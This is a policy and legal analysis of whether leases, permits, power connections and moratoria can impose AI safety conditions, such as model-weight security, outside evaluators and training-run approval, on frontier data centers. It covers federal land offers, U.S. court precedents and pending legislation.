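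The institute's cost figures show why speed matters more than the price of power here. A data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip, or roughly $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost about $550 a year per chip. A government that halved the power bill would save the developer $275 a year per chip. Getting the campus running six months sooner would save the developer more than $5,000 per chip in the cost of idle equipment, assuming the chips had already arrived.

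In a zone, the government would lend money for new power plants, shorten environmental reviews and give the projects priority for scarce turbines and transformers. Much of this would rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defense. The institute suggested that the Act might override state and local restrictions such as zoning. In return, the builders, operators and users of the data centers would have to defend them against the most sophisticated attackers. The institute's starting points for these defenses included the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. Intelligence agencies would help by screening staff and trying to break in. The proposal deals with the OpenAI problem better than the order did because it covers users as well as owners.

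The institute criticized Biden's order for lacking a full plan for faster permits, requiring clean power, and setting security requirements too weak to stop a capable foreign government. Under the order, tenants would have had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean generation, pay for the agencies' environmental reviews, and plan for sharing spare computing with small firms and buying American-made chips. A developer might have accepted the security standards and still rejected the lease because of these other terms. An administration that cared most about model security would do better to relax them.

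The conditions for Special Compute Zones would have covered no operating site, because the 5 GW threshold is more than five times the size of Colossus 2. They address theft but do little about a model that is dangerous even when only its developer has it. The institute's security package does not require outsiders to test what a model can do.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) a month before Biden's order. Its proposal relies more on ordinary land management. Agencies would steer development through competitive leasing and performance incentives, drawing on their experience with renewable energy on public land. The foundation also calls for stricter security than at conventional data centers. One advantage of competition is that the government can score bids on security instead of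 guessing how much security a developer will tolerate, but this works only if several companies want the site.

AI Now Institute's *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land* calls for a ban on leases and easements for private AI infrastructure. If a ban proves impossible, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* asks Congress to require that the data centers be publicly owned and serve public research. The data centers could not support weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, or run on gas or nuclear power, and operators would report monthly to a federal agency. These conditions go much further than Biden's and are meant to replace commercial frontier training on federal land, whereas the Institute for Progress wants to attract that training there and make it secure. They would also have a firmer legal basis, because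 Congress can set conditions that an agency could not impose under its leasing statute.

### The offers since July 2025

Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits revoked Executive Order 14141 but kept the idea of using federal land. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites in April, and it chose four the day after Trump signed the order: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The AI Safety Institute also still existed, though the Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, so the government could have kept the evaluation term and changed only the institute's name.

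The Department of Energy does not seem to have set conditions on AI models at Oak Ridge, the site for which the most detail is available. A procurement database's summaries of the department's *Request for Proposals* and draft ground lease describe a property deal lasting 20 to 30 years, with options to renew. The department would judge proposals first on the financial return to the government and the bidder's financial capability. The bidder had to be a US company with majority domestic ownership and disclose its foreign connections. The only future tenants the department restricted were foreign ones. The summaries mention site security rules, but no standard for model weights and no evaluation of models. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the department also wanted bidders to show cybersecurity compliance, in what appears to be the same solicitation. That could help protect weights,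 depending on which standard the department has in mind.

Under the Oak Ridge draft lease, the Department of Energy could remove the tenant in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed. Unlike the federal grid powers, a clause like this doesn't depend on an electricity shortage or a threat to reliability. If a president declared an emergency over a dangerous model, the department might have a contractual right to end the lease. But this would be a slow and clumsy way to stop a training run, and the developer could copy the weights to another data center before it left.

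The other Energy Department offers have a similar emphasis. At Paducah, department staff would review the security risks of any lease involving foreign ownership, and a tenant could not transfer its rights to a foreign-influenced company without written consent, according to a summary of the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. The Idaho solicitation favored projects that served the department's work in science, energy or national security (Holland & Knight, 2025). Of the four AI terms in Biden's order, the one on investors has carried over most clearly. It also requires the least knowledge of AI, since an official can check a company's shareholders without examining a model.

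The military offers contain even less about AI. The Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) offered land at five bases for private commercial use. Developers would pay rent and, if they built a power plant on site, give the Air Force the right of first refusal on the electricity. That right would help keep the base supplied, but it would not let the Air Force shut off the computers. Breaking Defense reports that each project had to devote at least 100 MW to AI work such as training or running models, and needed no direct connection to national defense. Bidders had to have completed at least three AI data centers of more than 100 MW in the previous three years, which is a test of construction experience rather than of the ability to keep a model safe.

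Doran and colleagues report that Army solicitations offered leases of up to 50 years at bases including Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas. The Army would have the right to inspect the site, and the tenant would have to restore the land at the end of the lease. These inspection rights are a useful starting point for a safety condition, because an official would already have a lawful reason to be on the site. But inspections would cover only the land and buildings unless the lease also gave the inspector access to the computers.

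Omitting safety terms from a federal lease matters more than omitting them from an ordinary one, because federal land is often outside other checks. Local zoning generally doesn't bind federal facilities, and the Paducah site isn't in any utility's certified territory. Some rules still apply. For example, Congress has made federal facilities follow state air pollution rules, and the Army's tenants must comply with state and local law. But a town that might have bargained with the developer over a rezoning may have no leverage.

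In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, chose the government contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. The plan is for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award, and that any agreement would depend on permits and on "safety and security evaluations." In context, the phrase appears to mean evaluations of the project at a nuclear site, not of AI models. The agency, which has long experience protecting secrets from foreign governments, could still ask for a security standard for model weights before it signs. Amentum is not a frontier AI developer, so the lease would have to bind whichever company eventually trained models there.

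### Would strict terms leave the sites empty?

Developers can avoid the conditions in a federal lease by building elsewhere. The Abilene data center and xAI's Memphis data centers are on private land. If the Energy Department required model evaluations and a private landowner in Texas didn't, a developer who disliked evaluations would go to Texas.

The record so far suggests that federal land can be hard to lease even without safety terms. In *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, Miller announced that no company would submit a proposal for land at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee. He did not give the companies' reasons. The safety terms in Biden's order can't be why, because they were no longer in force and the Air Force's published notice had no similar terms. The Air Force has still gone on to offer about 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska, according to ExecutiveGov's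 *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*.

Building on federal land brings burdens that a private site may not. The lease normally brings the project under NEPA. The Energy Department offers its sites "as is," and some have decades of contamination. Tenants must pay to dismantle the project at the end of the lease, and a military commander may object to anything that interferes with the base. Doran and colleagues conclude that federal land might be too difficult and time-consuming to develop for an industry growing so rapidly. In January 2026 the Energy Department also paused all its AI land solicitations for an internal review.

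The schedule is a particular problem. According to Perkins Coie, the department expected bidders to take six to 18 months to develop a data center and one to two years to build it. If that schedule starts with Amentum's selection in July 2026, the Savannah River data center would open between January 2028 and January 2030. The first part of the Abilene campus took 15 months to build.

The objection is therefore strong against adding terms to the current offers, where the government asks for full rent and does little to speed up the project. It is weaker against a deal like the one the Institute for Progress proposed. If federal land came with a finished environmental review and a working power connection, a developer might gain a year, and a rule about guarding model weights would be a modest burden in comparison. Some developers should already be spending that money on security anyway. Advance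 approval of training runs and a government power switch would perhaps be the hardest terms to get developers to accept, because both could take away the time they had hoped to save.

Companies accept intrusive terms when they want something from the government. Doran and colleagues note that typical federal contracts, including those for the use of a data center, can require security certification, incident reporting and audits. A contractor that gives the government false information can face liability under the False Claims Act and lose the right to bid on federal work. Those penalties are easier to use than eviction, since the government can fine a company without closing a campus that cost billions of dollars. A lease with safety terms would need similar penalties, stronger than a warning letter but short of termination.

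Even good lease terms would currently apply to few data centers. Most of the federal offers list acres instead of megawatts, so any estimate of the federal share is rough. The Savannah River data center would be 1 GW, and Perkins Coie estimates that Paducah could support up to 3 GW of generation. The Institute for Progress forecast that AI data centers worldwide would add about 130 GW between 2024 and 2030. If both sites were built to those figures and all the power went to AI, they would supply about 3% of that growth, or about 6% of U.S. growth if half of the total took place in the United States. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* lists up to 100,000 acres on offer in Idaho, which could raise the share considerably if developers came. As of July 2026, the Savannah River project was still under negotiation, while Abilene alone had approval for 1.2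 GW on private land.

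## Would an AI safety condition on a permit or power connection survive in court?

A developer can turn down a federal lease, but it can't burn gas without an air permit or, in most places, buy power from anyone except the local utility. It therefore has more reason to sue over a safety condition imposed by a regulator than over one in a lease. No court appears to have ruled on a regulator's AI safety condition by early December 2026. Even the simpler disputes over data center moratoria have produced little case law, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), so any prediction has to rest on cases about other kinds of project.

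The developer's lawyers would probably first argue that the agency has no authority over AI models, since winning on that point would end the case. They could then argue that the condition has too little to do with the project, that federal law overrides it, or that it violates constitutional protections for speech and interstate commerce.

### Did lawmakers give the agency this power?

The leading case on regulators acting outside their subject is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. FPC* (1976). In 1972 the NAACP and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to make the power and gas companies it regulated adopt affirmative action programs, and to accept complaints from people who believed a company had discriminated against them. The commission refused, saying it had no jurisdiction. The groups argued that the commission's statutes repeatedly referred to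 the public interest, and that ending job discrimination plainly served it.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed that it was an important national goal and that Congress could have given the commission the job, but he found no sign that Congress had done so. He interpreted "public interest" in light of the statutes' main purpose, which was to encourage plentiful supplies of energy at reasonable prices. No justice dissented. By nearly the same reasoning, a court could find that protecting model weights may be an important national goal and that Congress could tell FERC to do it, but that the Federal Power Act is about electricity.

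The Court left the commission some authority over costs. When a company has to give back pay to someone it refused to hire, it pays twice for the same work, and the commission should stop it from charging customers for the second payment. A similar argument might work for AI. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines for a campus, and a government then shuts the campus because of a dangerous model. A commission has a legitimate interest in who pays for the lines, so it could require the developer to post security against a shutdown. But the Court limited this authority to costs that can be demonstrably measured, and Justice Lewis Powell stressed in a concurrence that speculative costs don't count. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a safety shutdown with much confidence. A commission would have a stronger legal position if it demanded the same collateral from every large customer,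 as Ohio's does from data centers.

Other cases give regulators broader authority. In *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC* (1973), Louisiana cities objected that a utility's bond issue would harm competition, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Power Commission generally had to consider such effects. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld rules on contracts between radio stations and networks, and rejected the idea that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate only the engineering side of radio. Stewart also noted that the FCC could regulate its licensees' hiring, because a station's staff affects whether its programs reflect the tastes of minority groups.

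These cases are consistent with *NAACP* because in each the subject was closely tied to the service the agency regulated. Competition affects the price of power, and a station's contracts and staff affect what listeners hear. Supporters of an AI safety condition would have to show a similar connection to electric service, and a rule against AI models helping someone design a pathogen almost certainly has none.

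Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), federal courts also set aside an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, even if those factors are important. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider compliance costs when it sets national air quality standards, because Congress had told it to base them on public health.

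State agencies answer mainly to state courts, which apply similar rules. If an air permit office refused a permit over worries about the AI model, it could lose in court even if the turbines' pollution would have justified a refusal. Delaying the permit without giving a reason is also risky, because the Clean Air Act requires a decision within one year of a complete application for a major construction permit, and a developer can ask a court to enforce that deadline.

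Until 2024, a federal agency could also hope that a court would defer to its reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, telling judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the government-approved observers they carried, and the Court sent it back without settling who should pay.

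An AI evaluator paid by the developer would resemble the observer on the herring boat. But the fisheries statute at least allowed the agency to put observers on boats, and the dispute was over who paid for them. None of the statutes that govern a campus's power or air permits mentions AI evaluators. *Loper Bright* doesn't bind state courts interpreting state law, though some states have also stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies. Ohio's supreme court held in *TWISM Enterprises v. State Board of Registration* (2022) that judges never have to defer to an agency's interpretation of the law.

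*Loper Bright* does less damage where Congress has openly given an official discretion, as it did in the military leasing statute.

The major questions doctrine would make such a condition harder for a federal agency to defend, because it requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions in much of the country, relying on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court let landlords resume evictions in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected an EPA plan to move the country's power generation away from coal, partly because the agency had no special expertise in how to balance the nation's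 energy sources.

If FERC required its approval before any training run above a compute threshold, it would be using a 1935 electricity law to decide which AI models companies may build, despite having no expertise in AI. A developer would have a very strong case against that requirement under the major questions doctrine. A court might not apply the doctrine to a single condition on one campus, but the agency would still need ordinary statutory authority to impose it.

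This argument could even apply when the federal government is the landlord. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court found that President Biden had probably exceeded his authority under the procurement statute by making contractors require their employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Although the government was acting as a customer, the court wanted a clearer legal basis for a term so far removed from what the government was buying. A lease term requiring the tenant to secure its model weights is easier to defend, because it would protect something the tenant keeps on the government's land.

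### Is the condition related enough to the project?

Towns and counties often have broader powers than a utility commission, because state laws let them zone for health, safety and general welfare. A developer fighting a condition on a rezoning might therefore rely more on the Constitution's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The Supreme Court has built limits on permit conditions from that clause in four main cases:

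- *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987): The Nollans wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said that they must let the public walk along their strip of beach, because the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court found no "essential nexus," or logical link, between the lost view and a path for people already on the beach.
- *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994): An Oregon city would let Florence Dolan enlarge her plumbing supply store only if she gave up land for a floodplain and a bike path. The Court held that a condition must also be roughly proportional to the project's impact, and that the city must make an individual finding to show it.
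- *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013): A Florida agency refused Coy Koontz a wetlands permit after he declined either to shrink his project or to pay for work on public wetlands miles away. The Court applied the same tests to demands for money, and to permits that an agency denies because the owner refused its terms.
- *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024): A California county charged George Sheetz $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The Court held that the tests also cover conditions a legislature imposes, but left open how closely a fee set for a whole class of projects must match each one.

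A town might approve a data center campus on the condition that the developer meet a security standard for model weights. The link between the condition and the project's harm would be closer than in *Nollan*, because a campus that holds valuable weights creates a risk of theft that the condition reduces. But the town would have to show that it had the authority to refuse the campus over that risk. Proportionality would also be hard to show, because the town would need evidence of how much danger this campus adds, and the developer would answer that it could train the same model in another state.

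The town may not have to pass these tests. The Court explained in *Koontz* that they apply only if the government would have had to pay compensation for ordering the same thing directly. A direct order to lock up model weights would not normally be a taking, because it regulates how a company handles its property and leaves the company in possession. The same is true of an order to install equipment that sheds power, and probably of a limit on the size of training runs. Courts judge rules like these under the much more lenient balancing test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and owners usually lose.

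A requirement to admit independent evaluators comes closer to a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it gave union organizers a right to enter their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. However, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that requiring access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or license should easily satisfy the nexus and proportionality tests. That passage would help defend an AI evaluation requirement if a court saw the evaluation as a safety inspection of the activity the permit covers. An air permit would be a poor place for the requirement because it covers turbines.

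Reports could raise a similar problem if they revealed trade secrets, which the Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA data on its pesticides, and the Court found no taking where the company knew when it submitted the data that the agency could disclose it, since accepting that risk was a condition of being allowed to sell the product. A report on who will train what at a site is therefore easier to defend if the developer knows the disclosure rules before it files, and easier still if the agency keeps the details confidential.

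For most safety conditions, state law would probably be a bigger obstacle than the Takings Clause. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia siting rules and local moratoriums for AI data centers*, a guide by a law student, explains that Virginia localities have only the powers the state expressly grants. They may accept in-kind commitments from a developer during a rezoning if the commitments are reasonably related to the project. Better fencing around a data center would qualify, but a promise to test models for hacking skill would be hard to justify. Legal 500 adds that courts can overturn a local board's decision on a specific permit if the board relied on speculation or personal opinion. A town would therefore need expert testimony about AI risk in its hearing record, which few planning departments could assemble.

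Recent suits over local halts on data centers show that challenges to a local government's authority can be effective. In May 2026, officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to stop new data centers in unincorporated areas for a year. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, arguing that the county had no power to impose the halt and had taken the company's property without compensation. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports that the county rescinded the halt and adopted an approval process instead. The law firm takes this as a sign that Texas counties lack broad power to stop projects.

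Nashville did better when the developer DC BLOX sued over the city's data center moratorium. A federal court largely dismissed the suit, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* (Akers). *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* (Monterose, 2026) reports that one reason was that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about which property interest it claimed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

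A condition may also be harder to defend if it is added after construction starts. In November 2026, about 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 MW. The real estate company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data center there, and sued nine days after the election. According to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026), Prologis claims a vested right, meaning that a city can't change the rules for a project after its developer has obtained valid permits and spent heavily in reliance on them. If Prologis wins, Ohio cities will have difficulty adding any new requirement, including one about AI, to a campus that is already under construction.

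A developer can also lose its chance to object to a condition. In *Lynch v. California Coastal Commission* (2017), homeowners in Encinitas, California, accepted a seawall permit with a 20-year limit and built the seawall while suing over the limit. The state's supreme court held that they had forfeited their objections by taking the benefit of the permit. A legally doubtful safety condition could survive in the same way if a developer in a hurry accepted it and built, though a competitor could still challenge a similar condition on its own permit.

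### What if the stated reason isn't the real one?

State lawmakers may be able to avoid many of these problems by stopping a project for a reason the law clearly allows. Two utilities challenged that approach in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976, California had barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste permanently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, while states keep their traditional power over the economics of electricity, such as whether a plant is needed and what customers pay.

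The Supreme Court let California's law stand. The state argued that its purpose was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down early, at customers' expense. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to search for legislators' motives. They reasoned that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state could refuse to approve a plant on economic grounds anyway. But they made clear that a halt based on radiation safety would have been invalid.

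The Court was even less willing to examine a state's motives in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, in southern Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining. The Atomic Energy Act leaves conventional mining on private land to the states, but it gives the federal government authority over the safety of milling the ore and storing the waste. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about those later steps. The state won 6–3. Three of the six justices in the majority thought judges should not examine legislative motives in a case like this. The other three relied mainly on the fact that the federal government doesn't regulate this kind of mining.

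Lower courts have sometimes been more suspicious of lawmakers' motives. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the state's only nuclear plant, because it concluded from the legislative record that lawmakers were mainly concerned about radiation. The decision came before *Virginia Uranium*, so it may no longer be a reliable guide.

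California needed an economic reason to halt new nuclear plants because Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government. Congress has not reserved AI safety in the same way, so *Pacific Gas & Electric* would not invalidate a state law that halted large data centers openly out of fear of the models. If Congress later bars states from regulating AI development, a state could still cite electricity prices or strain on the grid, and a court following the precedents above would probably not ask whether legislators were privately worried about superintelligence.

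A safety condition can't rely on this approach, because its text reveals its purpose. A state could plausibly defend a law that stops all new loads above 100 MW as a grid measure, but not one that stops them until outside evaluators have tested the models. The nuclear precedent therefore helps a state delay a frontier campus, but does little to help it require particular safety measures there.

Courts are less willing to accept an agency's stated reasons than a legislature's. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the federal government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court concluded from the record that this reason was contrived, and blocked the question. If a utility commission's emails showed that it had invented a grid problem because its members feared an AI model, the developer would cite that case.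 State courts would decide for themselves whether to follow it.

### Has the federal government taken this subject from the states?

No federal statute barred state AI laws as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to put a similar limit in the annual defense bill failed later that year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On December 2, 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

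President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. The Justice Department and xAI both challenged Colorado's AI law in court, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

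Section 8 of the order told Trump's advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws, with an exception for otherwise lawful ones on "AI compute and data center infrastructure." The exception applies only to the draft bill, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a data center law or protect the state's grants. It also leaves open whether a rule about models trained in a data center counts as a rule about infrastructure.

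The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, recommends that Congress preserve state zoning laws and state authority over where AI infrastructure goes. It also recommends that states "not be permitted to regulate AI development," because AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. If Congress followed both recommendations, a county could keep a training campus away from a school, but it probably couldn't approve the campus on the condition that the developer test its models.

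A second executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 sets up a voluntary program for government testing of frontier models before release, and the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This clause doesn't forbid such a requirement under some other law, and it doesn't bind states. A later section preserves the authority agencies already have. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the order as explicitly prohibiting licensing or preclearance requirements, which is broader than what the clause provides.

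The June order would therefore not bar the Air Force from requiring training approval in a lease. But it gives the Secretary of the Air Force no new power to do so, and the Secretary works for a president who clearly does not want such a requirement.

The Justice Department might also argue that a state condition interferes with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it conflicted with the president's approach to settling those claims, on which he had signed agreements with European governments. A zoning condition on model security would conflict only with a general preference for light regulation, which is a much weaker basis for overriding a state.

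Congress came closest to acting through two bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 discussion draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would probably have invalidated most safety conditions in a state data center law.

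The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would bar states from imposing new obligations on them for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a third-party summary, states could still apply general laws that don't target developers.

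The three areas would affect the five test conditions differently. A requirement to admit evaluators looks like third-party auditing, so the bill would block it. A duty to report planned training might count as risk transparency, depending on what the report contained. Weight security, power shedding and approval of large runs don't clearly fit any of the three areas. The ban would also cover political subdivisions, which include counties and cities, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

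The bill could also restrict federal bodies. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and make that power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An Energy Secretary who wanted to cut a campus's power or end its lease at a national laboratory because of a dangerous model would probably have to go through the Commerce Department.

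The bill may change considerably. On November 19, Trahan proposed that it override only less protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may move ahead without Obernolte and that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Under her version, a state requirement for stricter audits would survive, but a utility commission would still need authority under state law to impose it, because the federal statute wouldn't grant that authority.

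Some defenders of state power would leave the most serious risks to the federal government. The National Governors Association took roughly that position in November, when it asked Congress to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children but leave risks of national and international scope to Washington (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

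### Speech and interstate commerce

A developer would probably add a First Amendment claim, and its strength would depend on the condition. Courts have treated computer code as speech when people use it to express ideas, and a developer could argue that a limit on training restricts what it may create. A rule about how much electricity or computing a company uses looks more like a rule about conduct. Reporting duties are more vulnerable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A confidential report on the size and date of a training run should be much safer than a public statement about a model's dangers, because it would contain facts rather than opinions on controversial subjects.

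The federal government faces a similar limit as a landlord. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. A lease could probably require a tenant to let officials test its models, but not to endorse the administration's views on AI.

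The dormant Commerce Clause, which courts have derived from Congress's power over interstate commerce, stops states from favoring local businesses or placing clearly excessive burdens on trade between states. Trump's December order directed the task force to use this argument. The Supreme Court weakened it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pork Californians eat. A condition on a campus in the state affects outsiders less directly than that ban did. The condition would be harder to defend if it also covered models the developer trained elsewhere.

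### The five conditions and four bodies

The ratings below are the author's reading of the statutes in force in early December 2026, and no court has tested them. They assume the body sets the condition before granting approval. The federal landlord rated here is a military department using its general leasing statute, which is broader than the Bureau of Land Management's. Power shedding rates favorably for FERC and state commissions only as a response to grid emergencies.

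| Condition | FERC | State utility commission | Air permit office | Federal landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report who will train what | **Doubtful:** it can collect data on a load's location, size and timing, but grid studies don't need details of the model | **Doubtful:** it can ask who will use the power and how demand will vary; the model itself is hard to link to service | **Likely unlawful:** its questions must concern the equipment and its emissions | **Likely lawful:** a landlord can ask who is using the site and for what |
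| Meet a security standard for model weights | **Likely unlawful:** reliability law protects grid equipment, not a customer's software | **Likely unlawful:** theft of weights doesn't affect electric service | **Likely unlawful:** weight security has no effect on air quality | **Likely lawful:** the secretary can find that it promotes national defense |
| Admit independent evaluators | **Likely unlawful:** it has no direct effect on rates or reliability | **Likely unlawful:** it falls outside utility regulation and conflicts with the duty to serve | **Likely unlawful:** inspectors may check compliance with air rules only | **Likely lawful:** the public interest standard is broad, though a tenant could call testing unrelated to property |
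| Be able to shed power on a government order | **Likely lawful:** as a term of transmission service; the October 2026 ruling left choices about cutting retail customers to the states | **Likely lawful:** Texas already requires it of new large loads | **Doubtful:** it can restrict turbines to control pollution, but has no power over grid supply | **Likely lawful:** the lease can say who may give the order and when |
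| Obtain approval before very large training runs | **Likely unlawful:** it would be a licensing system for AI without clear authority from Congress | **Likely unlawful:** training is legal, and the utility must serve lawful customers | **Likely unlawful:** it can cap emissions, but not the amount of computing | **Doubtful:** the statute is broad, but this goes furthest beyond managing property and invites a major questions challenge |

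## What have construction moratoria been used to demand?

A moratorium stops approvals for a whole class of projects until officials finish a study, adopt new rules or pass a law. A developer can meet a condition that a regulator puts on one campus and then build, but it cannot lift a moratorium itself. A moratorium therefore puts pressure on lawmakers as much as on developers.

A moratorium avoids some of the legal problems with safety conditions, because a town that stops every data center for a year doesn't have to show that a rule on model weights is related to one campus's impact. The town still needs the legal power to impose a halt, which usually has to be temporary. According to Legal 500, a court would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use. Most moratoria stop zoning decisions, site plans, or water and sewer service, and a few stop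 electrical service.

The state and local halts have mostly demanded time to write rules on electricity, water and noise. One bill in Congress demands much more.

### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Under the text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

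- It is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale." This test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define the phrase.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

A data center can meet the second test without doing any AI work. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would count if it could draw more than 20 MW. But AI chips need unusually dense racks, so an inspector could apply this test by looking at the equipment, without knowing what models ran on it. The bill also treats connected sites under common control as one data center, so a developer couldn't get below 20 MW by dividing a campus among its subsidiaries.

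The bill would ban building or upgrading covered sites from the day it became law, including campuses that were half finished. It doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old racks with ones that hold newer chips might count. The ban would limit how much compute developers could add, but finished data centers could keep running. Colossus 2, for example, could keep training models on the chips it already had.

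The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured three things:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
2. Workers share in the economic gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the wealth of AI companies.
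3. New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

The first item is close to a safety condition, but it applies later than the test condition on very large training runs. A developer could train a model of any size and use it inside the company without permission, and would need approval only to release a product. S. 4214 doesn't require security for model weights or outside evaluators, but it leaves the details of the review to the later law, which could add either.

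The list would not bind a later Congress, which could end the halt with a one-line repeal if the president signed it. But developers that dislike federal AI rules now benefit when Congress does nothing, and a moratorium would give them a reason to support some kind of law because they couldn't expand until Congress acted.

The breadth of the list weakens that incentive. In the opinion column *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) objects that the bill amounts to an open-ended ban, because Congress would have to agree on everything from labor policy to the meaning of "safe AI." He opposes moratoria in general, but he is right that agreement would be difficult. An AI safety group that wanted only the approval system would also have to wait for a deal on union labor and on how to share the industry's wealth, or persuade Congress to drop those demands.

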